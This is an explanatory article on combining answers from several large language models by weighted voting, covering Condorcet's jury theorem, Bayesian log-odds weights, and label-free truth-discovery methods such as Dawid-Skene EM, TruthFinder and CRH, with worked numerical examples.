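# Weighted voting among large language models: truth discovery, the LLM-Ensemble algorithm, and whether weights beat an unweighted vote

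## Several models, conflicting answers and no answer key

Weighted voting is a way to get one answer from several large language models (LLMs) that disagree. LLMs are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each model answers the same question, and its answer counts as a vote. An unweighted vote counts every model equally, while a weighted vote counts some models more because they seem more likely to be right. Choosing the weights is hard without an answer key, so most methods infer them from the pattern of agreement between the models over many questions.

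To show how they mark answers, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) use a question in *AA-Omniscience* that asks for the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. Their sample replies are 24.8, 25, 28.0 and an admission of not being certain. They can mark 24.8 as correct because they have a reference answer. Suppose instead that four models had sent those replies to someone who needs the number and has no reference answer. That person would have to pick one without knowing which model to trust, and would also have to decide whether 25 is a vote for 24.8 or a rival to it.

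Researchers who test voting methods have reference answers, but they hide them from the method until grading. The factuality they report is the share of answers that match the reference, which depends partly on the matching rule. Jackson and colleagues tell their grading model to accept "Michelle" as the name of Barack Obama's wife, but to reject "1.5" as a software version number when the reference is "1.5.0". References can also be wrong or out of date. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) gave the true height of Mount Everest as 29,029 feet, against 29,035 and 29,002 in other search results. In 2020 Nepal and China announced a new measurement of 8,848.86 metres, or about 29,032 feet, so a model that gives the newer figure could be marked wrong if the reference is the older one.

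### How much current models differ

Weights are useful only if the models differ in reliability, meaning the probability that a model gives the true answer to a question of the kind being asked. They do differ, and AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, gives some idea of how much. Jackson and colleagues built it at Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the first version with v1.1, dropping questions that had become too easy and repairing ambiguous or faulty ones. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, v1.1 has 3,000 private questions with open answers, and each model gets one attempt at each, without tools. The instructions in the original test stated that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer.

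Many models guess anyway. The benchmark's hallucination rate looks only at the questions that a model failed to get right, and measures the share of them on which it gave a wrong answer, as opposed to a partly correct one or none:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) shows that in late October the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, but 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's November models guessed even more often, with rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

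GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate of 59% leaves out the questions it answered correctly, so it isn't the share of all questions the model gets wrong. For voting, it is more useful to know how often a model is right when it gives an answer. One can estimate this from the hallucination rate, the accuracy (correct answers as a share of all questions) and the net score (the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong), ignoring partly correct answers. The table gives this estimate for three models from October and for Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67.

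| Model | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Correct, when it commits to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 79% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 87% |

Claude Opus 5.5 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, yet an answer from Carbon is more likely to be right. An unweighted vote doesn't account for this difference. Some of the gap is probably due to selection, because Carbon gives no answer to many questions that are hard for it, while Opus 5.5 attempts them. The two could be much closer in accuracy on the questions both answer, but totals like these can't show whether they are.

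A model's reliability also varies by subject. In the 2025 results, which cover models that are now old, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. A single weight per model therefore makes most sense when the questions are all of one kind.

### Sources, questions and votes

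A source is anything that reports answers, here usually a language model or one configuration of a model, such as the same model with a different prompt. There are N sources, numbered i = 1 to N, and M questions, numbered j = 1 to M. Each question has K possible answers, exactly one of which is true; yⱼ is the true answer to question j. In a multiple-choice test, K is the number of options. For open questions, someone must first merge the replies that mean the same thing, such as 29,029 feet and 8,848 metres, and K is then the number of distinct answers.

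Write xᵢⱼ for the answer that source i gives to question j. Together these answers form a table of votes, with a row for each question and a column for each source. Li and colleagues have a small one, in which three sources give the birthplaces of six politicians:

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Virginia | Virginia | Maryland |
| Lincoln | Illinois | Kentucky | Kentucky |
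| Gandhi | Delhi | Porbandar | Mumbai |
| Kennedy | Texas | Massachusetts | Massachusetts |
| Obama | Kenya | Hawaii | Kenya |
| F. Roosevelt | Georgia | New York | New York |

This table is full, but tables of model answers often have gaps. When a model declines to answer, its cell is left empty and adds no vote to any answer. Some models leave more gaps than others. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions on the first version of AA-Omniscience, while Claude Opus 5 attempted 87.8%.

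The unweighted vote takes each row on its own and picks the answer with the most votes:

nⱼ(k) = the number of sources i with xᵢⱼ = k; choose the k with the largest nⱼ(k)

Most papers call this majority voting, though it is strictly a plurality vote, because the winner needs more votes than any rival but not more than half. In the table, it gets Washington, Lincoln, Kennedy and Roosevelt right. It breaks a three-way tie at random for Gandhi, and wrongly places Obama's birth in Kenya by two votes to one.

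The weighted vote gives each source i a weight wᵢ and adds up weights where the unweighted vote counts heads:

Wⱼ(k) = the sum of wᵢ over the sources i with xᵢⱼ = k; choose the k with the largest Wⱼ(k)

A weighted vote with equal weights gives the same result as an unweighted vote. With weights of 1, 3 and 1, Source 2 outvotes the other two together, and all six answers are correct, including Porbandar as Gandhi's birthplace and Hawaii as Obama's. Source 2 made no mistakes here, so anyone with the answer key would have good reason to give it a weight of 3. Li and colleagues present these six answers as the output of truth discovery, which infers the true answers and the sources' reliability together, usually without an answer key.

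The eighteen cells illustrate the result but can't support it by themselves. Sources 2 and 3 agree with each other about three people, and each agrees with Source 1 about one. Swapping the names of Sources 2 and 3 would leave this pattern unchanged, so it gives no reason to favour Source 2. A longer table could break the symmetry. If Source 2 is better than Source 3, and Source 1 does better than chance, then over many questions Source 2 should agree with Source 1 more often than Source 3 does. Label-free methods, which use no known correct answers, rely on such differences, while the unweighted vote ignores them. Zhao, Rubinstein and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration* (2012), call the unweighted vote "stateless" because a source's next vote counts as much as any other's, however often that source has proved unreliable.

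### Condorcet's jury theorem

A strong argument for an unweighted majority vote dates from 1785, when the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet considered a jury deciding between two options, one of them correct. He assumed that every juror has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that jurors err independently. Under those assumptions, the majority of a larger jury (with an odd number of members, to avoid ties) is more likely to be right than the majority of a smaller one, and the probability approaches 1 as the jury grows.

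Suppose that three models answer yes-or-no questions independently and each is right 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is right in either case, so its accuracy is 0.784, about eight percentage points better than any one model. With five such models it rises to 0.837, and with eleven to 0.922.

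The gain from voting depends on each of these assumptions. If the three models are right only 40% of the time, the same sum gives 0.352, so voting is less accurate than using a single model. If they are right 70% of the time but two of them always give the same answer, that pair decides every vote, and accuracy drops back to 0.7. Much of the case for or against voting therefore depends on how often real models err together, which has to be measured.

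Unequal reliability can also make an unweighted vote less accurate than the best model. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, with independent errors. The majority is then right with probability 0.792, which is better than either weaker model but well below the strongest. Anyone who knew which model was strongest would do better to ask it alone. A weighted vote can avoid this loss by giving that model enough weight to overrule the other two, and there is a formula for the best weights when the reliabilities are known. Under Condorcet's own assumptions, jurors are equally reliable, so the unweighted vote is already the best one.

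Condorcet's threshold of one half applies to questions with two options. With more options, the wrong votes can scatter, so a source can be useful even if it is wrong most of the time. If there are four options, and each of three models independently picks the true one with probability 0.4 and each false one with probability 0.2, the plurality vote, with ties broken at random, is right with probability 0.448, compared with 0.352 in the two-option case. Christian List and Robert Goodin extended the theorem to more than two options. They showed that if voters are independent and each is more likely to pick the true option than any particular false one, the probability that the plurality vote is right also approaches 1 as the group grows. This is encouraging for open factual questions, which have many possible wrong answers, but less so if the models tend to give the same wrong answer.

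### Voting among other ways of combining models

Voting is only one way to use several models at once. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods by when the combining happens, and *Merge, Ensemble, and Cooperate!* (2024) uses the same division.

Some methods act before any model generates text. A router sends each question to the model that seems best suited to it. This saves compute because only one model has to answer, but Chen and colleagues point out that routers typically learn each model's strengths from past answers that someone has to label as correct or incorrect.

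Other methods combine the models during generation. At each step, each model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and the method averages these probabilities across models or picks one model's token. This gives control over each token, but it requires access to the probabilities and a way to match the models' vocabularies, because different models split text into different tokens.

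Weighted voting comes after generation, when every model has finished its answer. In its plain form it uses only the answers, so it works with models that outsiders can reach only through a company's interface, and with models that have different vocabularies. The drawback is that every model has to answer every question. Chen and colleagues also put cascades in this last group. A cascade queries one model first, often a cheap one, and queries a stronger one only if the first answer looks doubtful.

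The names are easy to confuse. Chen and colleagues use "LLM Ensemble" for the whole field, including routers and cascades. "LLM-Ensemble", with a hyphen, is a weighted-voting algorithm that Fang and colleagues published in 2024. In lower case, "ensemble" means any combination of models.

The problem is much older than language models. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate clinicians' error rates when they record different answers for the same patient and nobody knows the patient's true condition. Crowdsourcing researchers later applied the idea to paid online workers who label images or text. Chen and colleagues describe this work, known as "learning from crowds", as the counterpart of combining finished model answers. Truth discovery grew out of database research by Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu, who from 2007 worked on websites that give conflicting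 information about the same thing. The two lines of research share some methods. For example, Li and colleagues mention expectation–maximisation, the algorithm Dawid and Skene used, as a way to infer which websites to believe.

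## The best weights when reliability is known

Suppose we know how reliable each model in a pool is from testing it on questions with known answers. When the models disagree on a new question whose answer is unknown, Bayes' theorem gives the weight each vote should have, under assumptions that real models only partly meet. Many methods that estimate reliability without labels start from the same formula.

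### Deriving the weights from Bayes' theorem

Take one question with K possible answers, and write pᵢ for the reliability of source i. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that answer k is true, given all the votes, is proportional to

P(k is true) × P(these votes, if k is true)

The best choice is the answer k with the largest product. If all K answers are equally likely before anyone votes, the first factor is 1/K for each of them and doesn't affect the choice.

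The other factor is the probability of a whole row of votes, which nobody could measure for every possible row. If the sources' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed (conditional independence), the row's probability can instead be calculated as a product with one factor per source. If two of the models were copies of each other, this product would count the same evidence twice.

Those factors depend on how each source errs. In the one-coin Dawid–Skene model, source i is right with probability pᵢ whatever the true answer is and, when wrong, is equally likely to give any of the K − 1 wrong answers. If k is true, source i contributes a factor of pᵢ if it voted for k and (1 − pᵢ)/(K − 1) if it voted for any other answer.

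Now divide the product by (1 − pᵢ)/(K − 1) for every source. The divisor is the same for every k, so the ranking of the answers doesn't change, but each source that voted against k now contributes a factor of 1. What remains is the product of (K − 1)pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over the sources that voted for k. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, which is a weighted vote with the weights

wᵢ = log[(K − 1)pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)]

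This is the log-odds weight, the logarithm of the ratio between a source's chance of being right and its chance of giving one particular wrong answer. With two possible answers, it is log[pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)]. The base of the logarithm doesn't matter, because changing it multiplies every weight by the same number. The figures below use natural logarithms. A source that declines to answer adds nothing, provided it is equally likely to decline whichever answer is true.

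The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published the two-answer rule in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, also cite a proof that Lloyd Shapley wrote in 1979. Statisticians call the same rule naive Bayes. Ben-Yashar and Paroush (2001) extended the theory to more than two options in *Optimal decision rules for fixed-size committees in polychotomous choice situations*, and Li and Yu (2014) give the formula for K answers in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) derived it for language models in *Beyond Majority Voting* and called it Optimal Weight. They proved that no other rule using the same votes and reliabilities has a higher expected accuracy, even if that rule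 isn't a weighted vote.

The assumption of equally likely answers is the easiest to relax. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984) shows that when one of two options is more likely beforehand, the best rule adds the logarithm of its prior odds to its total. Suppose that 90% of the statements in a fact-checking task are true. "True" then starts with a lead of log 9, or 2.20, as if a model with 90% reliability had already voted for it. Three models with 60% reliability have a combined weight of only 1.22, so even if all three vote "false", the best answer is still "true". A similar constant covers cases where one kind of mistake is worse than the other.

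For multiple-choice questions, Ai and colleagues shuffle the options at random, so the true answer is equally likely to be A, B, C or D, and a model's errors fall evenly on the other letters. This works only if the order of the options doesn't influence the model's choice. Shuffling also doesn't make the models' answers conditionally independent. If two models both mistake Sydney for the capital of Australia, they will pick the same wrong letter wherever "Sydney" lands, and the formula will overstate how much evidence their agreement provides.

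### Two strong models and three weak ones

An example from Shapley and Grofman shows how much the weights can add. Five sources with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 answer questions with two options, and their errors are independent. Each strong source has a weight of log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, and each weak one has a weight of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. When the two strong sources agree, their combined weight of 4.39 exceeds the 1.22 of the three weak sources together, so their answer wins. When the strong sources disagree, their weights cancel and the majority of the weak sources decides the answer.

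The accuracy of each rule depends on how many of the strong sources are right. If both are right, the unweighted vote is correct when at least one of the three weak sources is also right, which has probability 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936. If only one is right, at least two weak sources must be right, which has probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. If neither is right, all three weak sources must be right, which has probability 0.6³ = 0.216.

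| Strong sources that are right | Probability | Unweighted vote right | Weighted vote right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.81 | 0.936 | 1 |
| One | 0.18 | 0.648 | 0.648 |
| Neither | 0.01 | 0.216 | 0 |
| Overall | | 0.877 | 0.927 |

Multiplying each row by its probability and adding up the results gives an accuracy of 0.758 + 0.117 + 0.002 = 0.877 for the unweighted vote and 0.810 + 0.117 = 0.927 for the weighted one. Either strong model alone is right 90% of the time, so the unweighted vote does worse than one strong model and the weighted vote does better, even though both votes use the same answers.

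The two rules give different answers only when both strong sources are on one side and all three weak ones are on the other, which happens on 5.4% of the questions. The strong pair is right in 24 out of 25 of those cases, but the unweighted vote always picks the weak sources' answer.

Taking away one strong and one weak source leaves 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the pool in which an unweighted vote was right 79.2% of the time. The weights are now 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The two weak sources have a combined weight of only 0.82, so the optimal vote always follows the strong source. It is right 90% of the time, and querying the weak sources doesn't improve it. The unweighted vote is less accurate because the two weak sources outvote a correct strong source on 14.4% of questions (0.9 × 0.4²) and an incorrect one on only 3.6% (0.1 × 0.6²).

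### When weights change the answer

Weights can change the result only when a smaller group of voters outweighs a larger one or the unweighted vote is tied. With three sources, two options, positive weights and no ties, a weighted vote either always follows one source or gives the same answers as an unweighted vote. In Shapley and Grofman's example, the sources have reliabilities of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, and the best rule is to follow the third. If the first source's reliability rises to 0.65, the best rule becomes an unweighted vote, which is right 71.9% of the time.

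A source's weight depends only on its own reliability, so someone who adds or removes a model can keep the other weights as they are. The third source has a weight of 0.85 both before and after this improvement, but its influence changes because the other two can now outvote it.

When voters are equally reliable, the best weights are equal, so an unweighted vote is already optimal. Ai and colleagues apply this to the common practice of sampling one model several times and taking the most frequent answer. Such samples often share errors, which breaks the assumption of independence, but weighting them still does not help because they are interchangeable, and there is no reason to trust the third sample more than the fifth. If the model gives the same wrong answer nearly every time, no choice of weights will correct it.

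Ai and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the gain when reliabilities are known and unequal. They generated 10,000 questions for four sources with independent errors and reliabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and varied the number of possible answers.

| | 2 answers | 4 answers | 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted vote | 85.1% | 92.6% | 95.5% |
| Best single source | 90.3% | 89.9% | 90.1% |
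| Optimal weights | 91.4% | 94.9% | 96.8% |

The weights add about six percentage points when there are two possible answers, but only slightly more than one when there are ten. With many wrong answers available, independent errors spread across them, so the correct answer often wins even without weights. Because the errors are independent, this is close to a best case for any kind of voting.

With two possible answers, the optimal vote improves on the unweighted vote only when the sources split two against two, which happens on 21% of questions. It never overturns a three-to-one majority, because the three weaker sources have a combined weight of 2.64, against 2.20 for the strongest. In a tie, it picks the side with the strongest source and is right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for the unweighted vote, which picks at random. Using the strongest source as a tie-breaker in an unweighted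 vote would do equally well, and requires knowing only which source is best.

### How exact the weights have to be

Very different weights can give identical results, because weights matter only in determining which combinations of voters win. Shapley and Grofman point out that, in the pool of five, weights of 0.26 for each strong source and 0.16 for each weak one give the same answer on every question as weights of 0.47 and 0.02. If the weak sources keep their correct weights, one could estimate the reliability of both strong sources at 65% instead of 90% without losing any accuracy.

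Other mistakes reduce accuracy more. Suppose one strong source is estimated at 94% accuracy and the other, correctly, at 90%. Their votes no longer cancel out when they disagree, and the first now needs the support of only one weak source to win. The vote's accuracy drops from 92.7% to 91.4% because it uses less of the information in the weak sources' answers.

Estimates near 100% are particularly risky. A model that gets 20 out of 20 test questions right has an estimated reliability of 1 and therefore an infinite weight, so it would overrule any number of others because of one short test. Berend and Kontorovich (2013) show in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* that the weights are no longer guaranteed to be optimal when the reliabilities are estimated from a test. Without some prior idea of how reliable the sources are likely to be, no rule is best for all the reliabilities they might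 have.

### When the weighted vote beats every member

With known reliabilities, the optimal vote is never less accurate than the best single model, because following that model is one of the rules it competes against. To do better, it must sometimes overrule the best model. With two options, Nitzan and Paroush show that following the best source is optimal if its weight is greater than the sum of all the others' weights, a result already in their 1982 paper. Ai and colleagues give the condition for K answers: if every source is better than chance, the weighted vote is strictly more accurate than source i when

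wᵢ < the sum of the other sources' weights

For a model with 90% reliability and helpers with 60%, the condition requires six helpers if there are two options, since five have a combined weight of only 2.03 against the strong model's 2.20. Six helpers raise accuracy only from 90% to 90.1%, because all six have to disagree with the strong model to overrule it, which rarely happens. Berend and Kontorovich bound the error of the optimal vote with a sum in which each source contributes (pᵢ − ½)wᵢ. By this measure, one more source with 90% reliability contributes as much as about 22 with 60%.

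More options make weak sources more useful, because two sources with independent errors are unlikely to agree on the same wrong answer out of ten. With ten options, the weights become 4.39 for the strong model and 2.60 for each weak one, so two weak models that agree can outvote the strong one. With only two options, they could not change the result. The optimal vote among models with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 is now right 92% of the time, compared with 90% for the strong model alone and 85% for the unweighted vote.

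Current models can differ enough in reliability for a small pool to fail the condition, although Ai and colleagues describe such a pool as an extreme case. In a choice between two answers, the AA-Omniscience estimates of 96% for Gemini 4 Argon and 79% for Claude Opus 5.5 would give weights of roughly 3.2 and 1.3. One model like Argon would then outvote two like Opus 5.5, but not three.

### Sources that do worse than chance

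The log-odds weight is zero when a source's reliability is 1/K, the accuracy of random guessing. With four options, a model that is right 40% of the time therefore has a weight of 0.69. Below 1/K the weight is negative, so a vote for an answer counts as evidence against it.

*Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) gives an extreme example with two options and three voters whose reliabilities are 0.8, 0.8 and 0. If all three agree, they are wrong, because the third voter always is. The unweighted vote is right only when both good voters are right, which happens 64% of the time, so it is worse than either good voter alone. Yet the third voter is the most informative, because doing the opposite of what that voter recommends always gives the right answer. The formula therefore gives the third voter a weight of minus infinity. With more options, a voter like this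 would be less useful, since its vote would rule out one answer without identifying the true one.

People are often reluctant to reverse votes. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) replaces the optimal weights with bounded ones because the optimal weights "can be problematic in a real life situation". Ai and colleagues suggest leaving out any model that does worse than guessing, which amounts to giving it a weight of zero. Leaving a model out discards information if it is wrong more often than chance. But a model that scores 45% on a short two-option test may just have been unlucky, and reversing its votes would then make the result worse.

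### What one weight per model leaves out

A single weight per model cannot reflect differences in its reliability across subjects. Suppose half the questions are about law and half about chemistry, each with two options. One model is right 95% of the time in law and 55% in chemistry, and another is right 75% of the time in both. Both average 75%, so they get the same weight, and their votes cancel out whenever they disagree. With ties broken at random, the pair is right 75% of the time, no better than either model alone. Separate weights for each subject would let the first model decide the law questions (weights of 2.94 against 1.10) and the second the chemistry questions (1.10 against 0.20), raising accuracy to 85%.

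Separate weights for each subject require sorting the questions and estimating each model's reliability from fewer questions per subject. Ai and colleagues leave open how to adapt the weights to each prompt.

The one-coin model also ignores any connection between a source's errors and the true answer. Some language models, for example, favour an option because of its position. On a task with two options, Ai and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, chose option A 76% of the time, while the small Qwen2.5 3B chose it only 21% of the time. The larger GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 14B both chose it close to half the time.

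A full confusion matrix can describe such habits by giving, for each possible true answer, the probability that the source will report each of the K answers. Suppose a model chooses A on 90% of the questions where A is true and on 60% of those where B is true. If A and B are each true half the time, the model chooses A 75% of the time and is right 65% of the time. A single reliability gives each of its votes a weight of 0.62. With the confusion matrix, a vote for A gets a weight of only log(0.9/0.6) = 0.41, because the model often chooses A anyway, while a vote for B gets log(0.4/0.1) = 1.39.

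To score an answer k, the optimal rule still adds up logarithms, but now they are logarithms of the probability that each source would have given its actual reply if k were true. Dietrich's *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* shows that, for two options, a similar form holds for any kind of input, such as a degree of belief instead of a vote.

The extra detail takes more data to estimate. A confusion matrix has K(K − 1) free numbers per source, compared with one in the one-coin model. With ten categories and eight models, that is 720 numbers instead of 8, and only questions whose true answer is k help to estimate the row for k. Li and Yu warn that the full matrix often overfits small datasets, picking up accidents of the sample. They also describe a compromise with K numbers per source, in which reliability depends on the true answer but errors are still spread evenly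 across the wrong answers.

A confusion matrix also needs answers that keep the same meaning across questions, such as "true" and "false" or a fixed list of product categories. It can't be built for open factual questions, because each has its own set of possible answers. It also wouldn't help with the models that differ in law and chemistry, because it separates questions by their true answer, not by subject.

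## Estimating truth and reliability together

The log-odds weights depend on each source's reliability, which is normally measured against an answer key. Without a key, reliability and truth have to be inferred from each other, since a source is reliable if it gives true answers and an answer is most likely to be true if reliable sources give it. The survey by Li and colleagues calls this the general principle of truth discovery.

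Most methods start with provisional answers, often those of the unweighted vote, and score each source by how well it matches them. The scores become the weights in a new vote, which gives new provisional answers. The methods repeat these two steps until the answers or the weights stop changing.

The first guess can be useful even when it is often wrong. In the earlier two-option pool with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the strong model agrees with the unweighted vote on 82% of questions and each weak model on 76%. Agreement with the vote ranks the models correctly but greatly understates the gap in their reliability. Whether repeating the steps widens the gap to its true size depends on the update rule.

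### Three ways to write the two steps

TruthFinder, which Yin, Han and Yu published in 2007 and 2008, gives each website i a trust tᵢ and each claim a confidence. A site's trust is the average confidence of its claims, and a claim's confidence depends on the sites that make it:

confidence = 1 − the product of (1 − tᵢ) over those sites

TruthFinder calculates a claim's confidence as the probability that at least one of the sites making it is right, assuming the sites err independently. Two sites with trust of 0.9 and 0.6 give a claim a confidence of 1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.96. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so TruthFinder is a weighted vote in which a site with trust tᵢ has a weight of −log(1 − tᵢ).

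The formula doesn't account for sites that disagree. If two sites, each with trust of 0.9, give Everest's height as 29,029 feet and 29,002 feet, both claims get a confidence of 0.9, although at most one can be true. Yin, Han and Yu therefore adjust the scores so that similar claims support each other and conflicting claims count against each other. This suits numbers and names, but someone has to define similarity for each kind of data.

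Li, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Resolving Conflicts in Heterogeneous Data by Truth Discovery and Source Reliability*, treat the problem as one of optimisation. Their method, CRH (Conflict Resolution on Heterogeneous Data), looks for the truths yⱼ and weights wᵢ that

minimise the sum over i of wᵢeᵢ, where eᵢ = the sum over j of d(yⱼ, xᵢⱼ), subject to the sum of exp(−wᵢ) being 1

Here d measures how far a report is from the proposed truth. For categories it is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, so eᵢ is the number of errors source i would have made. Without the constraint, large negative weights could make the total arbitrarily low.

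CRH alternates between the two unknowns. With the weights fixed, the best answers for categories are those of the weighted vote. With the answers fixed, the best weights are

wᵢ = −log(eᵢ / the sum of all sources' errors)

A source responsible for a tenth of the total error gets a weight of 2.30, and one responsible for half of it gets 0.69.

In an example from the CRH paper, three databases list the city and height of five people. The first correctly lists Joe's city as Washington, DC, and the other two list New York. After the first round, the databases' weights are 0.27, 0.25 and 0.13, so New York still wins. After the second, they are 0.56, 0.45 and 0.01, so the first database outweighs the other two combined. This result depends heavily on the heights, because the third database is wrong by at least 10 centimetres for every person, while the cities alone barely distinguish it from the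 first. Pooling different kinds of question helps only if a source that is good at one kind is also good at the others, which is often untrue of language models.

The third approach starts from a probability model of how the votes arise. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gave each clinician a full confusion matrix. *SkillAggregation* (Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues, 2024) fitted the same kind of model to language models that judge yes-or-no questions, assuming both answers were equally likely beforehand. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) adapted the one-coin version, which gives each source a single reliability pᵢ, to language models that answer questions.

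If all K answers are equally likely beforehand, the one-coin model gives the whole table of votes the probability

the product over j of (1/K) × the sum over k of P(the votes on question j, if k is true)

This is the likelihood, and it depends only on the reliabilities, because the sum covers every possible true answer. Expectation–maximisation (EM) searches for the reliabilities that maximise the likelihood by alternating between two steps.

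- The E-step uses the current reliabilities to compute γⱼ(k), the probability that k is the true answer to question j, by the same Bayesian calculation that gave the log-odds weights.
- The M-step sets pᵢ to the average of γⱼ(xᵢⱼ) over the questions source i answered.

The E-step computes the probability that each answer is correct, and the most probable answer is the one that wins the log-odds vote. The M-step then estimates each model's accuracy. If the true answers were known, this would be the model's share of correct answers. Since they aren't, an answer with a probability of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a correct answer. A round of EM never lowers the likelihood.

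### One round of EM with four models

Suppose models A, B, C and D answer five two-option questions. In the table, X is the answer that A and B give, and its starting probability is its share of the votes.

| Question | Voted for X | Voted against X | Starting probability of X | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | D | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 2 | A, B, C | D | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 3 | A, B, D | C | 0.75 | 0.86 |
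| 4 | A, B, C, D | none | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 5 | A, B | C, D | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The M-step comes first and averages the probabilities of each model's answers. For A and B this gives (0.75 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 1 + 0.5)/5 = 0.75. C's answer to question 3 has a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.75, which lowers its average to 0.65. D has the same reduction on two questions, so its average is 0.55.

The E-step then applies these reliabilities to every question. On question 5, the odds in favour of A and B's answer are

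(0.75/0.25)² / [(0.65/0.35) × (0.55/0.45)] = 9 / 2.27 = 3.97

which is a probability of 0.80. An unweighted vote would have to break the tie at random. EM breaks it using the first three questions, on which C and D dissented and A and B never did.

Further rounds widen the gap between A and B and the other two models. The second M-step gives 0.89 for A and B, 0.63 for C and 0.43 for D, and the probability on question 5 rises to 0.98. The reliabilities converge to 1 for A and B, 0.6 for C and 0.4 for D. The values for C and D are the shares of questions on which each agrees with A and B. Five questions are far too few to show that two models never make mistakes, but the calculation doesn't account for the small number of questions.

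All these numbers would be the same if B merely copied A. Under conditional independence, two sources can agree on every two-option question only if both are always right or both are always wrong, so EM treats a copy of A as a second independent source that is always right. Without B, C and D outvote A two to one on question 5. One round of EM on these three models gives C and D's answer a probability of 0.60, so the best answer depends on whether B is independent of A. Detecting copying requires evidence beyond the agreement itself.

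Unanimous questions also affect the estimates. Leaving out question 4 lowers the first estimates to 0.69 for A and B, 0.56 for C and 0.44 for D, which puts D below chance and makes its weight negative. Rozza and colleagues leave out unanimous questions when the only candidate answers are those the models gave, because there is then only one candidate and any reliabilities fit equally well. When the options are fixed in advance, as in a multiple-choice test, they include unanimous questions because agreement is evidence of reliability. The choice made little difference in their data, where only about ten of some 720 multiple-choice questions were unanimous.

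### Where the methods coincide

Li and colleagues observe that iterative, optimisation-based and probabilistic methods end up with similar update rules. The similarity is easy to see if all three know the true reliabilities, so that TruthFinder's trust and one minus CRH's error rate both equal pᵢ:

- TruthFinder: −log(1 − pᵢ)
- CRH: −log(1 − pᵢ) + log(the sum of all sources' error rates)
- log-odds weight: −log(1 − pᵢ) + log pᵢ + log(K − 1)

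For a source that is right 90% of the time on two-option questions, TruthFinder's weight is 2.30 and the log-odds weight is 2.20. The gap is larger for weak sources. A source that guesses between the two options has a log-odds weight of zero and a TruthFinder weight of 0.69.

That can change the result. Suppose three independent models have reliabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6 on two-option questions, and each method uses these true values.

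| Weights | Strong model | Each weak model | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1.39 | 0.41 | 80.0% |
| TruthFinder | 1.61 | 0.92 | 74.4% |
| CRH, divided by total error | 1.61 | 0.92 | 74.4% |
| CRH, divided by largest error | 0.69 | 0 | 80.0% |

With the weights in the two middle rows, the weak models can outvote the strong one, so the result is the same as an unweighted vote. The last row uses the variant from Li and colleagues' CRH experiments, which divides by the largest error of any source to emphasise the differences. The least accurate source then always gets a weight of zero, however good it is. In the earlier pool of two models with 90% reliability and three with 60%, all three weak models would have zero weight. When the two strong models disagreed, no other model could break the tie, and accuracy would fall from 92.7% to 90%.

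CRH is also closely related to the one-coin model. If one settles on a single answer per question, the logarithm of the probability of the votes is

the sum over i of (M log pᵢ − wᵢeᵢ)

where wᵢ is the log-odds weight and eᵢ the number of errors on M questions. Maximising this means minimising the same weighted error as in CRH, with the term in log pᵢ taking the place of CRH's constraint. Such a procedure is known as hard EM, because it treats the provisional answers as certain. The iterative weighted majority voting of Li and Yu also commits to one answer per question in each round.

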